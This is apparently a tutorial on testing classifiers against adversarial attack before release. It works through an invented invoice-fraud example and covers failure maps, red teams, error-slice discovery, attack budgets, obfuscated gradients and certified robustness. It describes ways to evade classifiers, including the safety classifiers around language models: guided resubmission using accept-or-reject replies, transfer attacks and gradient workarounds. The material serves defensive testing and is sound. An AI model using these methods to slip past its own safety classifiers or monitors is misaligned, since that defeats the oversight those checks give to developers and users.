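# Defending a classifier before release: how known failure conditions guide training data, layered defences and release plans

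## Classifiers, attackers and failure conditions

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A mail filter sorts messages into malicious and harmless, a car's camera software identifies the type of road sign ahead, and the safety classifiers around a language model screen users' requests, the model's answers, or both. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, then estimate its error rate on examples they kept out of training. That estimate is usually a fair forecast of performance in use when nobody benefits from errors, but spammers do benefit and look for inputs that cause them.

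In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend that designers identify the relevant threats before deployment, simulate the attacks, add countermeasures where they seem necessary, and then repeat the process.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a class. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) writes this score as g(x), where x is the input in numerical form. The model labels x malicious if g(x) reaches a threshold and harmless otherwise. With more than two classes, the model usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The decision boundary between two classes consists of the inputs on which they tie for the highest score (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019, in the review *Adversarial Learning in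 Statistical Classification*).

Suppose that a mail filter handles a test set of 10,000 messages as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more inputs of both kinds, so the miss rate falls and the false positive rate rises. The two errors are seldom equally serious. In spam filtering, losing an important message is worse than receiving one more advertisement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that designers of spam filters already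 account for this difference in training.

Slightly moving the threshold offers little protection against a competent attacker. It would catch an input that only just crosses the boundary, so Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who pushes the score as far towards harmless as the permitted changes allow.

### Altered inputs and the allowed set

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that the classifier mislabels it. To say exactly when one succeeds, let c(x) be the true class of x, as a careful human judge would assign it, and f(x) the class that the model predicts. Let A(x) be the allowed set, meaning every input into which the attacker may turn x. If the model classifies x correctly, an adversarial example for x is any x′ that meets all of these conditions:

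x′ ∈ A(x),  c(x′) = c(x),  f(x′) ≠ c(x).

To apply the definition, we have to specify A(x). Image research usually restricts it to small changes in pixel values. One version lets each pixel change by at most some amount ε, and another limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the shortest change r that made a network assign x + r to a wrong class of their choosing. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered version that a person cannot tell from the original.

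Pixel distance is convenient because a tiny change cannot alter what a picture shows, so the tester can assume c(x′) = c(x) and automate the whole test. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who made the metric popular with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers.) Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but for most images the pixel distance is large.

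Many real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, as cases described by Gilmer and colleagues show. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because the viewers want the attacker to succeed. Someone blacklisted by a face recognition system needs a disguise that guards will take for a real face, but it need not resemble their own. Spammers and malware authors can write whatever they like as long as the advertisement arrives or the program runs, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can show it anything. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service in which the attacker would need undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

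Gilmer and colleagues then tested a defence against attacks outside the convention it was built for. The best defence at the time on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had survived many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed every time when they repainted the background and left the digit alone. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack, while clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. A classifier's robust accuracy under one set of allowed changes may therefore collapse when a wider set is allowed.

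### What the attacker can reach and know

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns to make errors. Miller and colleagues describe early work in which both attacks succeeded against the same kind of spam filter. Spammers could evade the filter by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. They could also poison it by sending legitimate-looking messages from a blacklisted address, because the filter kept learning and treated those messages as new examples of spam. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. Controlling the sources of training data helps against poisoning but does not prevent evasion, which also works on models trained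 on clean data.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model, and the literature distinguishes three grades.

Full knowledge, or white-box access, means the attacker has the model's design, trained parameters and training data. The attacker can then use the gradient of the score to find the small change to the input that lowers the score fastest, and repeat this step by step. This is a very strong assumption, and real attackers seldom compute gradients, but testers use it to learn how much damage a worst-case attacker could do.

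An attacker with partial knowledge, or grey-box access, typically knows the type of model and the features it uses but not its parameters or training data. Biggio and colleagues assume such an attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate classifier on it and attack the surrogate. An attack built on one model and used against another is called a transfer attack, and whether it works has to be tested. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples against a small digit-recognition network and fed them to a wider one, which misclassified 6.6% of them. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples built against the wider one. Neither network had made errors on the original images, even with added random noise somewhat stronger than the adversarial changes.

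An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the labels or scores that the classifier returns. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier this way. Biggio and Roli call this level of access "zero knowledge" but point out that the attacker always knows something. For example, anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it learned from animal pictures and takes pixels as input. Someone attacking a malware detector has to find out whether it examines a program's code or the program's behaviour when it runs, because adding code that never runs doesn't affect a detector that examines behaviour.

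An attacker may also know the classifier without knowing the system around it. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may learn everything about a classifier, because secrecy is an unreliable defence, but find it less plausible that the attacker will know as much about a separate detector running beside it. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. All such assumptions belong in the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

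### Why the average is a poor guide

The 5% miss rate in the table is an average over one set of test messages. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 harmful messages carried their text inside a picture, and that the filter missed 36 of these and only 14 of the other 960. The miss rate is then 90% for picture messages and about 1.5% for the rest. The picture format is an example of a failure condition, a describable combination of input type, attacker access and surrounding system under which the classifier errs unusually often or with unusually little effort from an attacker. The average obscures this weakness because few of the test messages had pictures. Once spammers discover it, they will send only picture messages, and the miss rate in use will climb towards 90% even though the filter has not changed.

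Ordinary testing assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. An attacker who chooses inputs breaks this assumption. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. A simple classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of altered ones. Gilmer and colleagues cite a result on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in a hundred million.

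How much the average error rate still matters is disputed, even within that last paper. According to the main text, a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making the system less secure, because an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until one gets through. Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in a separate section that for security the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. In the paper's example of how to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack, one hardened model was preferable to an undefended one only if the attacker in question would be present at least 7.1% of the time. Both positions seem right about part of the problem, and a tester can take account of both by recording the average error rate for ordinary traffic separately from the rate for each failure condition. A failure map is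 a table of failure conditions that gives the measured error rate, the resources an attack needs and the uncertainty for each one.

### From spam to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988, but its practical history starts with spam. A linear spam filter scores a message by adding up a weight for each of its features. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past such a filter and still leave it readable. Marco Barreno and colleagues published a general classification of attacks in 2006. In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers began to hide their text in attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known images and with text-recognition software. Spammers then added noise that stopped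 the software from reading the text, and filter makers turned to classifiers that learned from visual features.

Research on evasion extended to neural networks in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used optimisation to construct evasive inputs. Szegedy's group worked on image recognition, and Biggio's on digits and malicious PDF files. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published a one-step method that needed little enough computation to make adversarial training (training on altered inputs with their correct labels) practical. Many researchers then entered the field, which led Biggio and Roli to point out that it had not begun in 2014 and that newcomers were rediscovering known results.

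### Why small changes work

Researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they lie in rare "pockets" of inputs that random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to an input to add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values changes by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The rise grows with the number of values, and an image has a great many.

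The success of the one-step method supports this view, but it may not be sufficient. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews rival explanations. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that the decision boundary tilts and so runs close to the data in directions along which the data hardly vary. Others held that networks are reliable on the kind of input they were trained on and brittle elsewhere, until David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among the familiar kind of input as well. The paper itself attributes adversarial examples to the excessive number of dimensions in the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given class.

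Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead attribute the weakness to "non-robust features" in the data, patterns that predict the class but that people cannot perceive and small changes can flip. They built a training set in which only such patterns predicted the label, and models trained on it still did well on ordinary images. Models given ordinary training on a set restricted to robust features were fairly robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit these features, while others exploit blind spots specific to one model's weights.

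Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, it reports only the second effect, so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability there is weaker.

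Which of these accounts is correct affects how to defend a classifier. If a weakness comes from the training data, it should reappear in any model trained on the same data, so using a second such model as a safeguard would offer less protection than it appears to. Retraining may well remove a blind spot that is specific to one set of weights. Some failure conditions can be explained without any of these accounts. For example, a filter that reads only text will miss a message inside a picture.

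## How to list the conditions under which a classifier fails

Before measuring anything, a tester has to list the conditions that form the rows of the failure map. The first step is to write down the harm that the classifier guards against, because that determines which errors belong on the list. Suppose a company's suppliers upload invoices to a website, where a classifier labels each one fraudulent or genuine. The harm is that the company pays a fraudster, so a genuine invoice with the wrong tax code doesn't belong on the list, however badly the classifier handles it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. Wrong results are the main worry for this company, but unavailability needs an entry too if staff pay invoices unchecked whenever the classifier is down.

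### The path of an input

The next step is to diagram each stage an invoice goes through between upload and payment. Suppose the website shrinks the image to a standard size, text-recognition software reads it, and a router detects the language and picks the matching version of the classifier. The company then pays accepted invoices, notifies the senders of rejected ones, and has a clerk check those the classifier is unsure about. If the text recognition misreads the account number, even a perfect classifier will be working from incorrect data.

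*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) says that research has concentrated on the model, although in practice the model is one part of a larger system. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) names 15 components of a typical working system, from the raw data store to performance-monitoring software. A research set-up usually lacks several of them, such as automatic retraining and checks on fresh data, so a list of failure conditions based on one will have gaps. Researchers have already attacked some of the neglected parts. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) cites one attack on the algorithm that rescales images before the model receives them, and another that puts invisible characters into text.

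Herpig's *Attack Surface of Machine Learning* recommends going through the machine learning process step by step, and notes that some entries will not apply to a given model. For example, nobody can poison the original training data of a model that learns only after deployment.

The drawing should also include the fallback. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently accepted, so we can't infer from it how many attacks succeeded outright.

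### Axes, cells and a reserve

The tester then chooses the axes along which conditions will vary. Five are useful for most classifiers. For the invoice classifier they might look like this:

| Axis | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Input type | Digital file, scan or photograph, each in a common or a rare language |
| Permitted changes | None; image quality; wording and layout |
| Attacker's access | Uploading only; accept-or-reject replies; scores; a copy of the classifier |
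| Number of attempts | 1; up to 10; up to 200 |
| Position in the system | Text recognition; language router; classifier; clerk |

The permitted changes depend on what the fraudster needs. The invoice must still name an account the fraudster controls and an amount worth stealing, but the logo, wording and paper can all change. Vassilev and colleagues report that attack methods from image research often produce impossible inputs in security applications, where a program must still run and traffic must still follow network protocols.

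Bitton and colleagues distinguish 11 levels of attacker access. Several concern the training data and its labels. Others separate an attacker who sees a score for each class from one who sees only the decision. One level covers an attacker who can only alter what a sensor records, for example by changing an object in front of a camera. A fraudster who photographs a forged invoice is close to this case.

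The table gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 864 cells, far too many to test, but most can be struck out quickly. Some are impossible, since an attacker who receives no reply cannot use replies to improve the next attempt. Others can wait, such as the column for visible scores if the company never shows scores to anyone. The reason for striking out each cell should be recorded, because it may no longer hold when the website changes. Each remaining cell gets a candidate failure stated precisely enough for a test to disprove it, such as "misses more fraud in photographs taken in dim light than in scans" rather than "struggles with bad images".

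Before the developers train or tune anything with the list, somebody should set aside a few attack families for later testing. A family is a group of similar attacks, such as all those that degrade the image. Holding back individual examples is not enough, because a classifier that has trained on a thousand blurred invoices will probably cope with the next one. The repainted backgrounds in Gilmer and colleagues' test came from a family that the defence was not built for. Vassilev and colleagues describe published defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. The drawback of reserving families is that the developers cannot learn from those attacks until the test is over, and once they have, the attacks can no longer serve as a held-out test. Someone outside the training team should keep the reserved attacks.

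### Published lists of attacks

Published taxonomies are the easiest source of candidate failure conditions. Vassilev and colleagues match each class of attack to the capabilities it requires. The six capabilities include control over training data, control over the inputs at the time of use, and permission to send queries. The tester can check which of them an invoice fraudster has. The fraudster certainly controls their own invoices and has some form of query access. They may also control some of the training data, because the company may retrain the classifier on past invoices, including theirs. Vassilev and colleagues don't claim that their taxonomy is complete. By July 2024, a single preprint server held more than 11,000 works on such attacks from 2021 onwards.

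MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue from an American non-profit research organisation, is closer to the methods of real attackers. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to a model. Each technique has a maturity label that grades the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that the lowest label, "Feasible", is for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. The next two are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Evading a model is labelled "Realized", whereas working out what family a model belongs to is only "Feasible". The labels help developers decide what to test first, but they grade techniques in general, so a "Feasible" one may still work well on the classifier in question.

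The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grows so quickly that any map based on it should be labelled with the release used. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one collaborative project produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that releases have become monthly. Much of the catalogue covers stolen accounts, malicious software packages and other matters that have little to do with misclassified invoices. A catalogue of fraud may be more useful for testing an invoice classifier. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, present a catalogue of how fraudsters behave, and note that fraud analysts and computer security staff each tend to see only part of a fraud.

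### What "similar model" leaves out

The fraudster may also try a transfer attack from a similar model. An entry that says only this leaves out the details that decide whether the attack works. Alecci and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to test large technology companies' models through their public interfaces. They needed a substitute model but did not know what data, class proportions or architecture (network design) the companies had used.

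The DUMB study by Alecci and colleagues varies the three conditions that give it its name: dataset sources, model architecture and balance. The attacker and defender can match or differ on each condition, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. The researchers collected photographs for three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) from two search engines, Bing and Google, and selected 10,000 images for each task and source. They trained three architectures at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 models, or 24 per task.

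Seven of the attacks compute their changes on a source model. Each of the 24 models was tested as a source against all 24 as targets, on three tasks, which required 24 × 24 × 3 × 7 = 12,096 tests. The six other attacks are simple edits that need no model, such as blurring the picture, inverting its colours or covering part of it with a black square. They added 864 tests, for a total of 12,960. Each set of altered images contained 300, all made from pictures the model had classified correctly.

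Architecture made the largest difference. The computed attacks did far better when the attacker and the target used the same architecture, and were nearly useless when they didn't. Attacks also transferred much better on the men-or-women task, where the models made more mistakes to begin with, than on the bikes-or-motorbikes task, which the models did almost perfectly. On the men-or-women task, the most successful attack, the only one of the seven designed for transfer, fooled nearly every target in four of the eight cases.

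In tests by Alecci and colleagues, simple edits lost to computed attacks roughly three times out of four. Out of 336 comparisons per task, a simple edit won 79 for bikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women, mostly where the architectures differed. The edits were not very effective in absolute terms, and the best of them, the black square, also damaged the picture most. They seem to have won mainly because the computed attacks had lost most of their effect. Alecci and colleagues also call simple edits a solid technique for attackers without access, which is stronger than these results support, but the edits still belong on the list because they take almost no effort to try.

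On the men-or-women task, Alecci and colleagues found that when the target classifier had learned from a 20/80 mixture, the strongest attack easily made members of the rarer class pass for the more common one, while the opposite was extremely hard. This should worry anyone who screens for something rare. Fraudulent invoices are rare in most training data, and a fraudster wants them to pass for the common class. Alecci and colleagues describe their tasks as somewhat artificial, so class imbalance is only a candidate for the invoice map until it is tested on invoices.

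The list therefore needs at least two transfer entries, one for attackers who use the defender's architecture and one for attackers who use another. Testing only the first would overstate the danger from an attacker who guesses the architecture wrongly, and testing only the second would understate the danger from one who guesses correctly. Guessing correctly may not be difficult because, as MITRE notes, organisations often take an openly available architecture and train it further on their own data.

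### Red teams

Catalogues start from techniques, but a red team (people or programs that deliberately try to make the system fail) can start from the goal and use whatever works, as fraudsters do. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service used by American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or other people's photographs and videos. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had got past the service with forged driving licences and wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A tester who knew only the research on small changes to pixels would probably not have thought to test disguises like these.

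Who is on the team therefore matters. In a study Appel cites, 24% of the machine learning practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers mentioned. For an invoice classifier, a sensible team would also include a clerk who has handled thousands of invoices and an investigator who has seen how people forge them.

### Automatic discovery of error groups

People look for failures where they expect them. Researchers have developed algorithms that instead look for groups of similar errors in the test data, called slices, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand.

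1. Embed the inputs. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar inputs get similar lists.
2. Cluster the errors. An algorithm looks for inputs that lie close together and that the classifier tends to get wrong.
3. Describe each cluster. A person, or a language model, looks at its members and puts into words what they have in common.
4. Test the description on new data. The tester collects fresh inputs that match the description and measures the error rate on them.

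*Domino* (2022), which introduced one such algorithm, defines a group as a function that takes an input and its true label and returns 1 if the input belongs to the group and 0 if not. So a collection of similar-looking errors becomes a usable group only when there is a rule for deciding whether new inputs belong to it.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often the described groups are real. Let D be all test images that show a certain object and Φ those among them that match a description. They define the gap as

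Gap = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ,

and count a description as correct if the gap exceeds 0.2, or 20 percentage points. They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects and ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a comparison they also made groups by drawing misclassified images at random. Each method supplied 20 groups. Fifteen computer science students then described 12 groups each, which gave 180 descriptions. For each one, Johnson and colleagues searched for further images that matched it and checked the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They found enough matching images to judge 136 descriptions.

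Of those, 70 were correct, or 51%. The rate was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the weaknesses that people described were either absent or too small to meet the threshold. A team that collected training data for every group on such a list would waste some of its effort.

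Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Where at least 15 of the 20 images on display fitted the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, against 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the algorithms search for groups with many errors. Suppose that the invoice classifier misses 10% of all fraudulent invoices, and also 10% of the 200 that have a handwritten note. An algorithm may pick out the 20 missed invoices with notes and present them as a group with 100% errors. The description "handwritten notes" fits all 20, even though notes make no difference to the error rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) concludes that automatic discovery is good for generating hypotheses, but that testing them requires every example that fits the description, including those the classifier got right.

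The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each group, and they all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. They gave three different ones for 30%. A red team can therefore have its members write descriptions separately and then test all of them.

Newer algorithms recover known groups more reliably. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use a type of classifier that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derives the class from them. They group errors by the concepts behind them. They tested the method on four image collections, each with two weak groups they already knew. For each known group, they took the ten most typical members of the best-matching cluster and measured what share belonged to that group. With concepts and classes trained together,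 CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00, Domino between 0.41 and 0.86, and plain clustering that ignored errors at most 0.15.

In one of their cases, "land birds in front of water" would have been too broad an entry for a failure map. These photographs were a known weak group, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly. In one cluster of errors that the method found, the model had wrongly judged the bird to be medium-sized, and almost all medium-sized birds in the collection were water birds.

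These scores measure how well an algorithm finds groups that somebody already knew about. Johnson and colleagues had criticised this kind of evaluation because in practice nobody has the full set of weak groups, and *HiBug2* (2025) reports finding no standard way to evaluate such methods. CB-SLICE builds its groups from errors alone, so its descriptions need the same test on complete groups as any others. It also requires a special model and reliable concept labels, and a company with an ordinary invoice classifier may have neither.

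### A worked map

After all this the invented company might arrive at the map below. Every figure in it is invented.

| Condition | Input and changes | Access and attempts | Position | Fraudulent invoices missed | Attack cost | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor photographs | Dim or blurred photograph, text unchanged | Uploading only; 1 attempt | Text recognition | 40 of 200 (20%) | A phone and a few minutes | All test photographs came from two phones |
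| B: language rare in training | Ordinary file in that language | Uploading only; 1 attempt | Router or classifier, not yet known | 14 of 40 (35%) | A translation | Few test invoices |
| C: guided resubmission | Any change to wording and layout; same account and amount | Accept-or-reject replies; up to 200 attempts | Classifier and the replies to senders | 45 of 50 (90%) within 200 tries | Up to 200 uploads and several days | One team, one method |

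Condition A came from automatic discovery. One reviewer described a cluster of missed invoices as "crumpled paper" and another as "bad light". On fresh invoices, only bad light made a difference. The clerk on the red team suggested condition B after noticing that invoices in one language hardly ever came back for checking. Condition C came from the published taxonomies, which describe ways to evade a classifier using only its decisions. A clustering algorithm could not have found C because the test set contains each invoice only once.

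The percentages for A and B are not directly comparable with the figure for C, because they are shares of single submissions, while C's is the share of invoices that got through at least once in 200 tries. If the tries were independent, a miss rate of about 1.15% per try would be enough to reach 90%, since 1 − (1 − 0.0115)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Guided tries are not independent, because each reply informs the next attempt, but the calculation shows how a low miss rate per try can produce a high overall rate. For B, the confidence interval around 35% would be wide with only 40 invoices.

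The map has a position column because the same miss can need different repairs depending on where it arises. If the router sends invoices in the rare language to the wrong version of the classifier, more training data in that language will not help much. The map also needs a row for A and B together, a dim photograph of an invoice in the rare language. Nobody has tested that combination, and multiplying or adding the rates for A and B would only be a guess at its rate.

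Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards, the standard summaries that developers publish with their models. A summary of the map could go there. However, in a study Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything under risks and limitations. The full map is better kept inside the company, since condition C in particular reads like instructions.

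### Conditions nobody thought to vary

Testing all 864 cells would cover five axes but leave any sixth axis untested. Before spammers began using pictures, for example, a careful tester of spam filters might have varied only the words, spelling and sender of each message. Catalogues have a similar limit because they contain techniques that somebody has already used or imagined, and CB-SLICE can explain an error only through concepts among its labels. Reserved attack families can show whether a defence works beyond the attacks it was trained on, but somebody had to know about those families to reserve them, so they provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has listed. An empty map row is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the map provides no evidence about conditions it doesn't include.

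## How to measure failure rates and attack costs

The usual number for a row of the failure map is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal under a stated budget. It means little if the budget is missing. In the invented invoice map, condition C let 45 of 50 fraudulent invoices through when the testers could resubmit each one up to 200 times. Suppose that their records (also invented) look like this:

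| Tries | Invoices still blocked at the start | Got through during these tries | Share of those still blocked | Total through so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 51–100 | 45 | 18 | 40% | 46% |
| 101–150 | 27 | 15 | 56% | 76% |
| 151–200 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 90% |

Plotting the last column against the number of tries gives a budget curve. According to this curve, a limit of 50 tries per invoice would cut the fraudster's success rate from 90% to 10%, provided the fraudster can't get around the limit by opening new accounts. The effect of such a limit can't be worked out from the 90% figure alone. The budget curves of two classifiers can also cross, so the one that is better against an attacker with ten tries can be worse against an attacker with 200.

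Tries are a natural unit for a website, but a poor one for comparing different kinds of attack. A step that computes gradients, for example, may take far more computing than a step that uses a second language model to write the next prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures attacks on language models in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The total includes the work of the model under attack, any gradient computation, any helper model that writes prompts, and the judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded. It leaves out human labour, so working days are probably a better unit for someone who forges invoices by hand.

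### Attacks designed for the defence

A low budget curve may mean that the classifier is strong, or only that the attack doesn't suit it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classification defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven got much of their apparent strength from hiding the gradient that such attackers usually follow. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them.

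Some of these defences passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Still others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each case. For example, because a cleaned image looks much like the original, they ran the real cleaning step when classifying but treated it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

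Six of the seven defences then fell to 9% accuracy or less, and the seventh fell to 55%. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits on image changes that each defence's designers had chosen, so the original tests were inadequate even within those limits. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used forms of adversarial training. One of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That is well below the 95% an ordinary network reached on unaltered pictures, but the designers' own tests had been sound.

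A tester can spot some hidden gradients by plotting the attack's success rate against how much it may change an image. With no limit, success should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the whole image. A curve that levels off below 100% points to a faulty attack. Other warning signs are that a much higher limit brings no more success, an attacker with full access to the model does worse than one who can only send queries, a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, or random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed.

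Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say that researchers nevertheless began to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, and argue that it cannot be conclusive. A defence that passes the checklist still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. For the invoice classifier, the red team needs a full description of the defence and enough time to design an attack against it. The team could still miss a method that works, and an attacker needs only one, so the map should record how long the team tried.

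### What a certificate guarantees

For some classifiers, we can prove that no attack within a stated set can succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a widely used method, which turns a trained classifier f into a new, "smoothed" classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input x, adds random noise to each, classifies them all with f, and returns the most common answer. A small change to x only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

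*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) sets out the formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p₂ the same probability for the runner-up. Then no change to x with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. As p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁, testers often use the simpler and more cautious R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

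Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a procedure in which they classify 100,000 noisy copies of an input and compute a lower confidence bound for p₁, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound isn't above one half, the classifier abstains. With σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the lower bound would be about 0.99993 and the radius about 0.95. A larger σ permits a larger radius but makes the inputs harder to classify accurately. Testers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius R of at least r.

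The radius guarantees that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. It is also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning a single grey-scale pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, which is more than the 0.95 in the example. Such a certificate would cover faint noise on an invoice but not a different logo, and the repainted backgrounds in Gilmer and colleagues' test would lie far outside it. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the company would have to classify many noisy copies of every invoice in daily use. It does not cover the language router or the text-recognition software. Certificates are valuable where the threat model consists of small numerical changes, but the company will have to rely on tests for most rows of the invoice map.

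### When no test attack succeeds

Every tested failure rate needs a confidence interval. For condition A (40 misses in 200 invoices), the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 26%. For condition B (14 in 40), it runs from about 22% to 50%. The intervals overlap, so B may not be worse than A.

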